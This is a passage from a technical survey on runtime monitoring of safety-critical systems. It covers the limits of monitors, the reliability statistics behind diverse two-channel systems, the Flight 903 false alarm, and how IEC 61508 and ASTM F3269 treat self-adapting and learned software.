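A property can also be monitorable even if a monitor can never report its violation. For example, the property that a backup pump eventually starts is monitorable because the verdict becomes "true" when the pump starts. But if the pump never starts, the monitor never reports a violation. Bollig lists a more complicated property with the same weakness, which could represent the requirement that either the backup pump starts at some point or the main pump never stops. If the main pump stops, the monitor can only wait for the backup to start. Safety engineers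 usually need a property whose violation always shows within a finite time.

Developers usually discard properties that are not monitorable, but *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) shows that a monitor can still partly verify some of them. Suppose a device must either pass its self-test at start-up or keep sending maintenance requests forever. If the device passes, the monitor returns "true" at once. If it fails, the monitor can no longer reach a final verdict, but it can report that none is possible.

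Adding a deadline, as Rushby did for the fuel pumps, allows the monitor to detect violations. But somebody has to choose the deadline, and it makes the requirement stricter. A system that grants a request after six seconds satisfies the original property but violates a five-second deadline. If one grant in 1,000 normally takes longer than five seconds and the system handles 1,000 requests an hour, the monitor will raise a false alarm about once an hour. A longer deadline would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real failures.

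*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) instead has the monitor predict the verdict and calculate a confidence level. The method assumes that the system is a Markov chain with finitely many states and that every possible step has at least a known minimum probability. The monitor builds the chain that best explains the observed steps and uses it to predict "true" or "false". It measures confidence by how much better this chain explains the observations than any chain that would give the opposite verdict.

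Suppose the system has granted all of its first 300 requests and the minimum probability is 0.01. In a rival chain, a request might lead to a state where the system never grants anything again. That step would have a probability of at least 0.01, so the chance of 300 grants in a row would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The observations therefore favour the prediction "true" by about 20 to 1. Fischer proves that the prediction eventually becomes correct and that confidence then grows without limit. But the monitor has to assume the minimum probability without verifying it. If it were one in a billion, the same confidence would require about three billion requests.

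### Models with the wrong structure

Quantitative verification at runtime can correct a wrong number in a model, because the system keeps estimating the number from new observations. It cannot correct a missing relationship in the same way. Suppose an operator controls a drone through two radio links, and the probability that both fail in the same minute must be at most 0.001. The model treats the links as independent, so this probability is

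P = x × y

where x and y are the probabilities that each link fails in a given minute. If engineers initially put both at 0.01 but the true value is 0.05, the software will gradually learn this. P then rises from 0.0001 to 0.0025, and the check correctly fails.

Now suppose each link fails in 2 per cent of minutes. The software estimates both values correctly, calculates P as 0.0004 and approves the drone. But both links depend on the same ground station, which loses power in 1 per cent of minutes. In the remaining minutes, each link fails separately about 1.01 per cent of the time. The true probability is

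P = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0101² ≈ 0.0101

This is 25 times the calculated value and ten times the limit, even though the model checker works correctly. More data about each link will not help, because the estimates are already correct. Replacing them with cautious ranges does not help either. If x and y both lie between 0.018 and 0.022, the model gives a P of at most 0.0005, so the drone still passes.

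The remedy is to test the model against data that the software did not use to estimate the model's parameters. The model predicts an average of 0.4 double failures in 1,000 minutes, but the true average is about ten. If the software also counted double failures, it would soon detect the error. But an engineer has to choose this comparison, and a model can be wrong in many other ways. The test also needs enough failures to count. If the ground station lost power only once in 100,000 minutes, this would cause a double failure about once in ten weeks of continuous operation. That rate would still be ten times a limit of one in a million.

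Cheng and colleagues call representing uncertainty the central challenge in constructing models at runtime. Uncertainty about a parameter is easier to represent because it can be expressed as a range. To represent uncertainty about structure, engineers would have to include several models, for example one with a shared ground station and one without, and they can include only the possibilities they have thought of.

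### Failures too rare to observe

A system that has run for a long time without failing has some evidence of its own reliability. How much evidence would support the limit for an airliner, 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour? If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, t must be long enough to reduce this probability to 0.05:

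t = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Supporting a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes about three billion hours without a failure. A single aircraft in continuous flight would need more than 340,000 years. The fleet in Rushby's derivation, 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 10,000 years. The fleet's total service life of about 10⁷ hours would support a limit of only about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 300 times too high. A limit of 10⁻³ per hour takes only 3,000 failure-free hours, or about four months of continuous operation.

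The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings do not change. Each time an adaptive system changes its configuration, it weakens the evidence from its earlier operating hours, because those hours count only if the change does not affect the failure rate. Showing that the failure rate is unaffected requires analysis, which operating hours cannot replace.

Operating experience can still strengthen a case that rests mainly on other evidence, but it reduces doubt about frequent failures far more than doubt about rare ones. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure, from proofs and reviews, that some software has no dangerous fault. If it has one, they expect it to cause a failure about once in 10,000 hours. After 100,000 hours without a failure, they can be more than 99.99 per cent sure that it has none. But if the fault would cause a failure only once in 100 million hours, which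 is still ten times the limit for an airliner, the same experience raises their confidence from 90 to just 90.01 per cent.

Engineers can also combine evidence about separate parts. If two redundant channels each run for 100,000 hours without failing, each probably has a failure rate below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is below 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the limit. The drone's two links show how wrong the assumption of independence can be. Rushby noted that experts had become sceptical of it even for programs written by separate teams.

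A record without failures is only as reliable as the method used to recognise failures. Rushby reports a result from research on assurance arguments that a growing number of tests without failures may reduce engineers' confidence in the method of judging the tests, without making the system seem more reliable, depending on what they believed beforehand. Engineers may have the same doubt about a monitor that has been silent for years. The effect disappears if another part of the argument supports an unconditional claim, for example with a proof that the software never divides by zero.

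### When can detection of unfamiliar inputs be learned?

A system with a learned component also needs to detect inputs unlike its training data. The monitors that do this are often learned too, usually from examples of familiar inputs alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a method can succeed under these conditions. They call detection learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, the method's expected error approaches the lowest its type of detector can achieve. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

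Without restrictions on those combinations, detection is not learnable. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. A blurred image might show an ordinary runway or an unknown object, and a detector cannot learn how to treat it from examples of runways alone. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap, and conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere. They also describe conditions that favour detection, such as unfamiliar images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style.

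*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches more optimistic results by relaxing the definition of learnability. The relaxed definition allows the number of training examples needed to depend on the familiar inputs, so developers may not be able to set that number in advance. Detection is then learnable if every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by more than some known distance.

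In this case, the system can use a simple rule and accept an input only if it lies within that distance of a training example. The rule never accepts an unfamiliar input. It may reject many familiar ones at first, but it rejects fewer as the examples fill in the familiar region. If developers also know a limit on the size of that region, they can calculate beforehand how many examples are enough.

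The number of examples needed to cover all possible inputs can be enormous. Suppose each measurement ranges from 0 to 1, and two inputs count as close if no measurement differs by more than 0.1. Five well-placed examples cover the range of a single measurement, but covering every combination of 20 measurements takes at least 5²⁰ examples, about 95 trillion. Real inputs usually occupy only a small part of this space. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that favourable properties of real data may explain why detectors often work reasonably well in practice.

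Developers cannot measure the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs when they have examples of only one kind. A safety argument that depends on this gap therefore has to assume its size, and the system cannot confirm the assumption from its training data. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that knowing the two kinds never overlap is not enough, because the gap between them could be arbitrarily small.

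As Dario and colleagues' runway example shows, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss many of a network's errors. Suppose a network processes 9,900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones. It misinterprets 1 per cent of the familiar images and 40 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, which makes 99 errors on the first group and 40 on the second. A perfect detector would flag all 100 unfamiliar images, including 60 that the network interpreted correctly, and would miss 99 of the 139 errors. To catch those, the system needs other evidence about the output, such as a GPS position to compare with the network's estimate.

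### Which limits could better methods remove?

Some of these limits come from the information available, so a human assessor with the same information would face them too. But an assessor can look for more information, and might find the shared power supply within minutes of visiting the drone's ground station. A running system can investigate itself only in ways its designers provided. For example, ENTRUST's underwater vehicle briefly switched on degraded sensors to test whether they had recovered. The table separates what is impossible in principle from what better methods or equipment could improve.

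| Subject | Limit of principle | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden faults | No monitor can distinguish two runs that produce the same observations. | Extra sensors or active tests can make the runs look different. |
| Unwritten assumptions | A record without alarms cannot show that the list of assumptions is complete. | Better hazard analysis and independent checks can reveal more of them. |
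| Properties without deadlines | No finite observation can settle whether every request will eventually be granted. | Deadlines allow violations to be detected, and statistical methods can support predictions. |
| Model structure | Estimates of a model's parameters cannot reveal every relationship that the model omits. | Software can compare several models with data that it did not use to fit them. |
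| Rare failures | About three billion failure-free hours are necessary to support 10⁻⁹ per hour by observation alone. | Proofs and evidence about separate parts can reduce the reliance on observation. |
| Unfamiliar inputs | No learned detector works for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. | Developers can design detectors for particular uses and justify the separation they assume. |

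## Who checks the monitor, and can its response do harm?

A common objection to monitoring is that the monitor may be faulty, even when the system has enough information to detect a danger. If engineers add a monitor because they cannot trust the main system, they need a reason to trust the monitor, and a second monitor added to check the first would need the same justification. Pike, Niller and Wegmann (2011), in *Runtime Verification for Ultra-Critical Systems*, ask "Who watches the watchmen?" and answer that nobody does, so the monitor is the last line of defence and must not fail.

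The usual reply is that a monitor can be far simpler than the system it observes. Software that steers a car through traffic may be impossible to verify, but a program that compares a distance with a limit may be short enough to prove correct, in which case it doesn't need another monitor to check it.

### What engineers have proved about monitors

A monitor generated from a formal property is usually a small state machine that updates its state after each new observation. An error in the update code could hide a violation. In *Towards Certified Runtime Verification*, Blech, Falcone and Becker (2012) wrote this code in Coq, software that checks mathematical proofs, and proved it correct. They then extracted executable programs from the verified code and applied them to an automotive example.

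NASA has funded a larger effort since 2008. Its Copilot software translates an engineer's specification of a monitor into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory and runs in a fixed number of steps. At first, the developers tested the translation by generating millions of random specifications and comparing the C code's output with that of an interpreter. In *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, Goodloe, Scott and Perez describe a later tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C code behaves as specified. Engineers do not have to trust the translator, because an error in its output would make the proof fail.

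Other errors can remain in the monitor. In Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, a monitor checks that two aircraft will stay at least five nautical miles apart. One analysis tool found that the monitor's code could divide by zero, because the engineers had initialised a variable to zero. Another warned that some results might be too large for the computer to represent, until the engineers supplied limits on the aircraft's positions and speeds. The C code also has to be compiled correctly, and the verified compiler that the team tried did not support many of their processors.

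The specification may be wrong too. NASA researchers had already proved that the formulas in this monitor guarantee separation, and Copilot could automatically re-prove many of their properties, such as that the verdict stays the same if the two aircraft swap roles. But a requirement such as "do not behave erratically" has no such formula, and a proof cannot show that engineers have formalized it correctly.

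### When every monitor agrees on the wrong speed

An experiment with Copilot shows that uncertainty can remain even when monitors work as designed. Aircraft calculate their airspeed from air pressure in pitot tubes, which can become blocked. Pike and colleagues fitted five tubes to a small-scale aircraft with four processors. Each processor ran a monitor and read two tubes, one shared by all four and one of its own. The monitors exchanged their readings and combined them by voting and averaging.

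The researchers made one processor send random, contradictory values to the others, and blocked some of the tubes with a cap or tape. The three working processors still agreed on a reliable value with one or two tubes blocked, but agreed on a wrong one with three blocked. Like Marzullo's rule, the method works only if few enough sensors are faulty, and proving the code correct would not have removed this limit.

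Goodloe asks more generally what a convincing argument for a monitor must establish. The main requirements are:

- Experts have validated the system requirements and assumptions behind the monitored property.
- The monitor can observe all the data it needs.
- The specification is correct, and the code implements it.
- A fault that disables the main system does not also disable the monitor.
- The monitor does not disrupt the main system or give attackers a way in.
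- It raises the alarm early enough, and the response makes the system safe.

A simple monitor makes the third requirement much easier to meet but helps less with the others. Some of the requirements also conflict. For example, Copilot reads the main program's variables at regular intervals, because inserting extra code could disturb the program's timing and require costly recertification. However, this method can miss a value that changes and then changes back between two readings.

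### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

*Reasoning About the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calculates how much a simple second channel can add to the reliability of a complex one. The work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The station's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and its backup was a much simpler hard-wired system. Either system could shut down the reactor.

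Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, meaning an occasion when the reactor must shut down. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect channel never fails, so this can happen only if the simple channel is imperfect.
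2. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does.
3. Whether the simple channel is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. It carries no information about whether the complex channel will fail on a particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

Therefore

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple channel has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 300,000 failure-free demands. Here the complex channel needs only about 3,000 failure-free demands, and proofs and reviews of the simple channel provide the rest of the confidence.

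Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels is not a valid way to calculate how often both fail, because the same demands may be difficult for both. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are difficult, and each channel fails on one in ten of these and on no others. Each channel's failure rate is then 10⁻³, so multiplying gives 10⁻⁶. But even if the channels fail independently on difficult demands, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of them, so the true rate of joint failure is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times higher.

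The bound assumes that "perfect" refers to the right safety property, that each channel can make the system safe by itself, and that assessors know p_A and p_B. In practice they have only estimates, and a doubt about one channel can spread to the other. For example, if the complex channel fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the simple channel's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the probability of a cause common to both channels:

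P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates for each channel when there is no common cause. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which raises the result in the example to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved both channels to 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Beyond a certain point, it is more useful to look for shared causes than to improve either channel.

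### What the monitor and the system share

A shared sensor is the most obvious common cause of failure in a system and its monitor. If a car's only distance sensor wrongly reports an empty road, the driving software may head for an obstacle and a monitor that works correctly will still approve. Many monitors have a similar weakness even if they share only software with the system. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often rely on its perception without checking it.

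Monitors for learned components check the perception itself, but they may share its inputs. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that receives the same inputs as the component and predicts how risky the component's output is. This monitor is also learned, so engineers cannot argue that it is simple enough to prove correct.

Channels can also share a mistaken requirement. On the A340 that ran short of fuel, both the fuel computers and the warning computer depended on the same flawed way of judging whether a fuel computer was healthy. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the warning computer may have ignored the independent low-fuel signal to prevent false alarms, because the fuel computers had better data.

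### A better driver can make the monitor less useful

Manufacturers may retrain a learned controller many times while leaving its monitor unchanged. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, show that it can be seriously misleading to measure the monitor's coverage (the proportion of potential accidents it prevents) only once and combine that figure with the accident rate of each new controller.

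Researchers saved five successive versions of a neural network as it learned to drive a simulated car, and tested each on 2,400 trips. The monitor used a laser sensor and conventional software to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers first recorded each trip without the monitor. If the trip ended in a crash, they replayed the same driving and allowed the monitor to brake in the last two seconds before the crash.

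| Traffic | Controller version | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Version 5 was the safer driver without the monitor, but with it, version 5 crashed slightly more often than version 2 in normal traffic and 18 per cent more often in heavier traffic. Version 5 had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger proportion of its remaining crashes were too difficult for the monitor to prevent. Using the coverage measured with version 2 to predict version 5's crash rate would have given an estimate 39 per cent too low, averaged over all four levels of traffic.

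This does not contradict Littlewood and Rushby's bound. A perfect monitor would prevent every crash no matter which controller was driving, so retraining could not reduce its coverage. This monitor was far from perfect, and how much it helped depended on which dangers the controller created. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must reassess the car and monitor together after every change to the controller.

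The simulated car was very unsafe, and the researchers do not claim that the figures apply to real vehicles. The experiment proves that the effect can occur, but not that it is common. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) found a milder version in robot learning. There, a model that interprets images assessed whether each attempt at a task had succeeded. As the robot's controller improved, the model detected a smaller share of the remaining failures, but undetected failures per attempt still fell. The controller had not learned to deceive the model, since all its training used the simulator's true results.

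A controller that trains with runtime assurance may also come to depend on it. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) tested for this by evaluating controllers from 880 experiments with and without the protection. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a controller that learned only the commands for balancing a pendulum, with the time between commands fixed, relied heavily on runtime assurance, which intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps. Good performance in such a test is weak evidence of what the learned controller can do alone.

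### The displays of Flight 903

A monitor can also do harm by raising a false alarm. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, levelled off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida. The pilots believed the automatic throttle was maintaining their speed, but it was not engaged. The aircraft slowed, stalled and rolled steeply to both sides, losing more than 3,000 feet.

During the upset, the main flight displays went blank. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that the display computers monitored their incoming data for implausible changes. If the roll angle changed faster than 40 degrees per second, a computer reset itself and ran a self-test. The data were correct, because the aircraft was rolling that fast. The first officer said the displays went blank "when the situation was at its gravest".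 The captain said they were gone for two to three seconds, which left the pilots with only standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude.

The pilots recovered control, although one passenger was seriously injured. The final report, as reproduced by NTSB Reports (1997), attributes the upset to the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and to use proper stall recovery techniques, not to the monitor. But the NTSB was concerned that losing the displays during an upset could critically affect a recovery. It recommended changing the software so that an upset could not trigger a reset, and warning pilots about the problem in the meantime.

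The monitor did what its designers intended, so proving it correct would not have prevented the reset. The mistake was treating a high roll rate as evidence of bad data. Littlewood and Rushby point out that how well a property indicates danger varies between situations, so it is a matter of reliability and assessors cannot include it in the monitor's probability of being perfect. They suggest adding checksums, extra digits that reveal whether data have changed in transmission. A checksum does not depend on how fast the aircraft is rolling, although it would not reveal a faulty sensor.

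### Choosing a threshold

Raising the limit above 40 degrees per second would have reduced false alarms, but the monitor would then have missed more faults. Suppose a fleet has 100 data faults, with false roll rates spread evenly between 0 and 200 degrees per second, and 40 real upsets, with maximum roll rates spread evenly between 0 and 80 degrees per second.

| Threshold (degrees per second) | Data faults missed | Displays lost in real upsets |
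|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 80 | 40 | 0 |

Every threshold in the table produces 40 errors in total, so the best choice depends on which error does more harm. The threshold should be 80 if losing the displays in an upset is worse than showing a false roll rate from an undetected fault, and 20 or lower if the undetected fault is worse. Engineers can reduce both errors at once only with better information, for example by comparing two independent sensors, which would both register a real roll.

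A missed danger causes harm only when the main system also fails, but a monitor can raise a false alarm at any time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore consider a probability of imperfection of 10⁻³ useful for missed dangers, but suggest something like 10⁻⁶ for false alarms if the response is dangerous. A less strict figure is enough if tests show that false alarms are rare, or if the response is mild. On the A340, a false fuel warning would only have made the pilots check the fuel system.

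The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 per cent of the cases when the car was safe. The simulation ran at ten steps a second. If each step counts as one case, a rate of 0.5 per cent means one false alarm every 20 seconds on average, although they may come in clusters. A real car could not brake hard each time. The experiment also did not account for accidents that false alarms might cause.

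Adding more monitors can also mean losing useful results. On the runway images studied by Dario and colleagues, combining a monitor for operating conditions with one for unfamiliar images reduced a measure of the remaining hazard from 0.202 to 0.127. But the availability cost, a measure of the useful results lost when monitors reject images, rose from zero to 0.275.

### When stopping is not safe

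A false alarm does little harm if the system can simply stop. Shutting down a reactor unnecessarily is expensive but normally leaves it safe, and the warehouse cart can wait in its aisle. But a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, which Terrosi and colleagues describe as frequent in road tests of some autonomous vehicles, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Goodloe notes that even a robot's safety when standing still depends on its surroundings. Freezing is the wrong response if its arm is pressing someone against a wall.

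The system then needs a fallback that keeps working, which raises the original objection in another form. Goodloe warns that in many fields, designing a response with assured safety may be as hard as designing the adaptive system itself. A monitor for aircraft separation can be a short formula. Even if that formula is proved correct, the manoeuvre that restores separation may be unsafe, because its safety depends on the positions and speeds of both aircraft and whatever else is nearby.

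Several monitors may also respond at once. If one makes a car brake while another makes it swerve, the combination may be dangerous even though engineers verified each response separately. Rushby therefore preferred to choose responses for the system as a whole, using a model that includes their wider effects. On the Boeing 777 with faulty accelerometers, for instance, the autopilot could have switched to another source of air data. Such a model could also have included the pilots' need for their displays during an upset, which the A300's display computers did not take into account.

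## What have regulators and standards accepted?

An authority can give credit for a runtime check in several ways. A certifier of the warehouse cart might accept tests showing that the load monitor works and approve the cart with the monitor as part of its design. A certifier who followed Rushby's proposal would also accept the monitor's later reports as evidence that the cart has kept to its 200 kg limit. It would be a much bigger step to let the cart change its own braking software, check the result and renew its own approval.

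Two standards show where people have set these limits. IEC 61508 is the general standard for programmable safety equipment. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft with software that is too difficult to certify by conventional means. For each, it matters whether the monitor counts toward approval or only adds protection, who decides what it checks, and whether the system may renew its own approval after a change.

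### Does IEC 61508 prohibit reconfiguration?

Engineers worldwide follow IEC 61508. In 2022 it was not a harmonised European standard (one listed in the EU's Official Journal), but *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains that manufacturers could still use it to support a declaration that a product meets EU rules. The standard covers equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, which stop an industrial process when it becomes dangerous. It therefore allows software to intervene in operation, provided that the software was developed and assessed beforehand.

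Trapp and Schneider wrote in 2014 that the standard prohibits dynamic reconfiguration. The draft software requirements for its first edition, IEC (1997), are less strict. They rate each technique at four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the most demanding:

| Technique | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection and diagnosis | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
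| Safety bag | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Graceful degradation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Fault correction by artificial intelligence | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended", but should explain why during safety planning and obtain the assessor's agreement. The 2010 edition was in force when Trapp and Schneider wrote, so it is unclear from the draft whether they described that edition correctly. The draft does show that the IEC strongly discouraged such techniques by default but allowed exceptions.

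The draft accepts a small runtime check in place of a restriction on the design. Programs can request extra memory while they run, which is risky because the memory may run out. A developer can either forbid such requests or have the program check each one when it is made. The draft treats the two measures as equivalent and gives them the same ratings, up to "highly recommended" at levels 3 and 4. The check happens in operation, but its rule is fixed, and engineers can verify in advance the code that applies it.

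### Changes need a person's authority

The draft's rules on modification are a greater obstacle to self-adaptation than its ratings. Each software modification needs an authorised request that states the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect, so a controller that modified its own program would need a request for every change. The developer must then analyse the effect on safety and, if there is one, return to an appropriate phase of development and repeat every phase after it. The plan must identify the staff and the competence they need. At levels 3 and 4, the draft highly recommends revalidating the complete system.

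Some adaptations need not count as modifications. ENTRUST's underwater vehicle chooses among 147 combinations of speed and sensors, and engineers could validate the program with all of them. The draft seems to allow this, because it has separate rules for adjustable parameters. Developers must verify that these parameters are protected against unreasonable values and unauthorised changes. The same argument is much harder to make for a neural network that keeps training, because nobody can validate its future versions in advance.

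Under these rules, the developer decides what a monitor checks, and the assessor judges the monitor as part of the design. The system may switch between settings that people have already examined, but it cannot approve a new program. The standard also sets a minimum level of independence for assessors, which a system that assessed itself could hardly meet.

### What the third edition changes

In November 2026 the 2010 edition was still the latest one published. Voting on the next edition's software requirements closed on 13 November, according to their catalogue entry, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The entry's list of main changes includes requirements for regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change, and separate guidance on data-driven systems, but not dynamic reconfiguration. The IEC's 2025 draft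 still had a clause on modification and a table of techniques for software architecture.

The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence, although the IEC mostly refers readers to guidance elsewhere. A draft that BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment sorts AI software into technology classes. The standard applies to class I as it stands, but to class II only with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440.

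Some guidance points towards runtime assurance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a technical report on AI and functional safety, lists supervision with constraints, and mechanisms for detecting trouble and switching, as possible measures. But the report's list does not establish how much credit an assessor should give these measures. Ladkin (2024), commenting on the report in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical applications.

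The railway industry is also moving slowly. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the industry's software standard that would acknowledge machine learning's potential and give examples of its use, but only outside safety-critical areas.

### Approving the monitor instead of the software

The first edition of ASTM's practice, from 2017, described some aircraft software as too challenging to verify with conventional methods such as DO-178C and IEC 61508. The current edition calls such software, such as a learned autopilot or a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, a "complex function". ASTM requires developers to bring the components around the complex function up to aviation standards, but not the function itself. These components are the monitor, the switch, the fallbacks (which ASTM calls recovery functions), and an input manager, which checks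 incoming data for consistency before the other components use them.

Suppose a learned program plans the route of a survey drone that must stay clear of a motorway. The designers define a boundary that the drone must never cross, and a threshold far enough inside it to leave time for a recovery. If the drone reaches the threshold, the monitor switches to a recovery function that turns the drone around. Both limits may vary with speed or wind, but only according to rules set during design. If the drone crosses the boundary, ASTM counts this as a failure of the runtime assurance system, even though the learned program chose the route, so responsibility for safety lies with the components that engineers can verify.

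This makes the monitor part of the case for approval, because without it the applicant would have no adequate argument for the learned program. But the case relies on evidence about the monitor that engineers gather before approval. They derive requirements from the practice, write them into the aircraft's specification, and verify and validate them. None of these steps uses the monitor's reports from later flights. The 2017 edition did suggest one use for such reports, noting that repeated recoveries in a single mission may indicate that the complex function is not performing properly. This is closer to Rushby's idea, although the reports would count against the software rather than in its favour.

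The argument is also limited to cases where the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can deal with it. If the drone can recover only by landing, detecting a failing battery over a lake does not make the flight safe.

After a recovery, the monitor may hand control of the drone back to the complex function without asking anyone. The existing approval covers this return of control to the learned program, but it does not cover a different program or a different boundary. ASTM expects developers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval, which would greatly help engineers who retrain a program every month. Such an upgrade is safe only if the monitor protects the new version as well as it did the old one. The driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues showed that retraining can make a monitor less useful, so engineers would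 have to test the monitor again with the retrained program.

### From an industry practice to an approval

A practice written by an industry committee does not bind a regulator. ASTM wrote that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions, and that it expected its practice to provide a way to accept them. ASTM's 2026 collection of standards still includes the 2021 edition. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the thinking behind a revision of the practice and has a co-author employed by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This shows that people at the FAA were interested in the practice, but not that the agency has accepted it.

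The FAA's treatment of other ASTM standards suggests what acceptance can involve. Its *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), which took effect on 18 November, lists standards that manufacturers of small aeroplanes may use to show that they meet the regulations. The FAA accepts many unchanged but alters others. In a standard on electrical loads, it replaces every "should" with "must". ASTM uses "should" for best practices and "shall" for requirements, so the same change to F3269 would have large effects by making its best practices mandatory. In another standard, the FAA rejects the tables that determine which requirements apply to which aircraft and leaves that decision to its own staff.

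The FAA also says that the list is for traditional aeroplanes, not novel designs, which need individual evaluation and may need modified rules. A small aeroplane with a learned autopilot would presumably count as novel. Its manufacturer could then follow an accepted standard exactly and still have to persuade the regulator that the standard suited the aircraft.

Some systems that monitor and intervene are already in service. One of ASTM's worked examples is automatic ground collision avoidance, which saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona. But the F-16 flew for decades without it, so the aircraft's original approval cannot have depended on it. Sizewell B is a closer case because assessors had to judge the reliability of its protection systems. As with collision avoidance, though, people had fixed the equipment's task in advance, and shutting down the reactor to protect it does not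 renew the station's approval.

### Did acceptance fall as predicted?

Trapp and Schneider predicted that authorities would become less willing to approve a system as it took over more of the safety engineers' work. In its 1997 draft, the IEC recommended graceful degradation and discouraged dynamic reconfiguration, which fits this prediction. If one of several processors fails in the chemical plant, software using graceful degradation drops less important functions, such as reports to the office, and keeps the coolant flowing. With dynamic reconfiguration, the software redistributes its functions over the remaining processors, which leaves engineers with more arrangements to examine.

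The draft also shows that the prediction leaves out how much harm a failure could do. At level 1, where the demands are lowest, the IEC recommended neither for nor against dynamic reconfiguration, so its resistance depended on the potential harm as well as on how much freedom the software had. A warehouse cart that can only bruise someone may therefore be allowed more freedom than a reactor's cooling system that adapts in the same way.

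F3269 admits software of almost any complexity, but it fits the exception that Trapp and Schneider had made for modules with a fully effective safety bag, and turns that exception into a method. Engineers still make nearly all the judgements themselves, however freely the learned program behaves. Trapp and Schneider had also observed that judging dynamic adaptation by conventional assurance would lead to the conclusion that nobody should use it at all. ASTM avoided that conclusion by applying conventional assurance only to the components around the complex function.

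Both standards are consistent with the prediction, but they mainly confirm its least surprising part, that rules fixed in advance are easier to accept. Neither tests the prediction for the upper part of the scale. That would require an authority to rule on a system that evaluates its own safety case, designs its own tests or revises its own list of hazards.

### Who answers for a verdict?

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, bases its case for caution partly on responsibility. British authorities expect developers to demonstrate, as necessary, that a system is safe. For established technology, developers usually do this by following standards, and where none exist they can argue from first principles. The methods used to build AI differ greatly from those the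 standards recommend, so developers need other arguments. The IET advises a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe, and it wants the responsibilities of owners and users to be clear.

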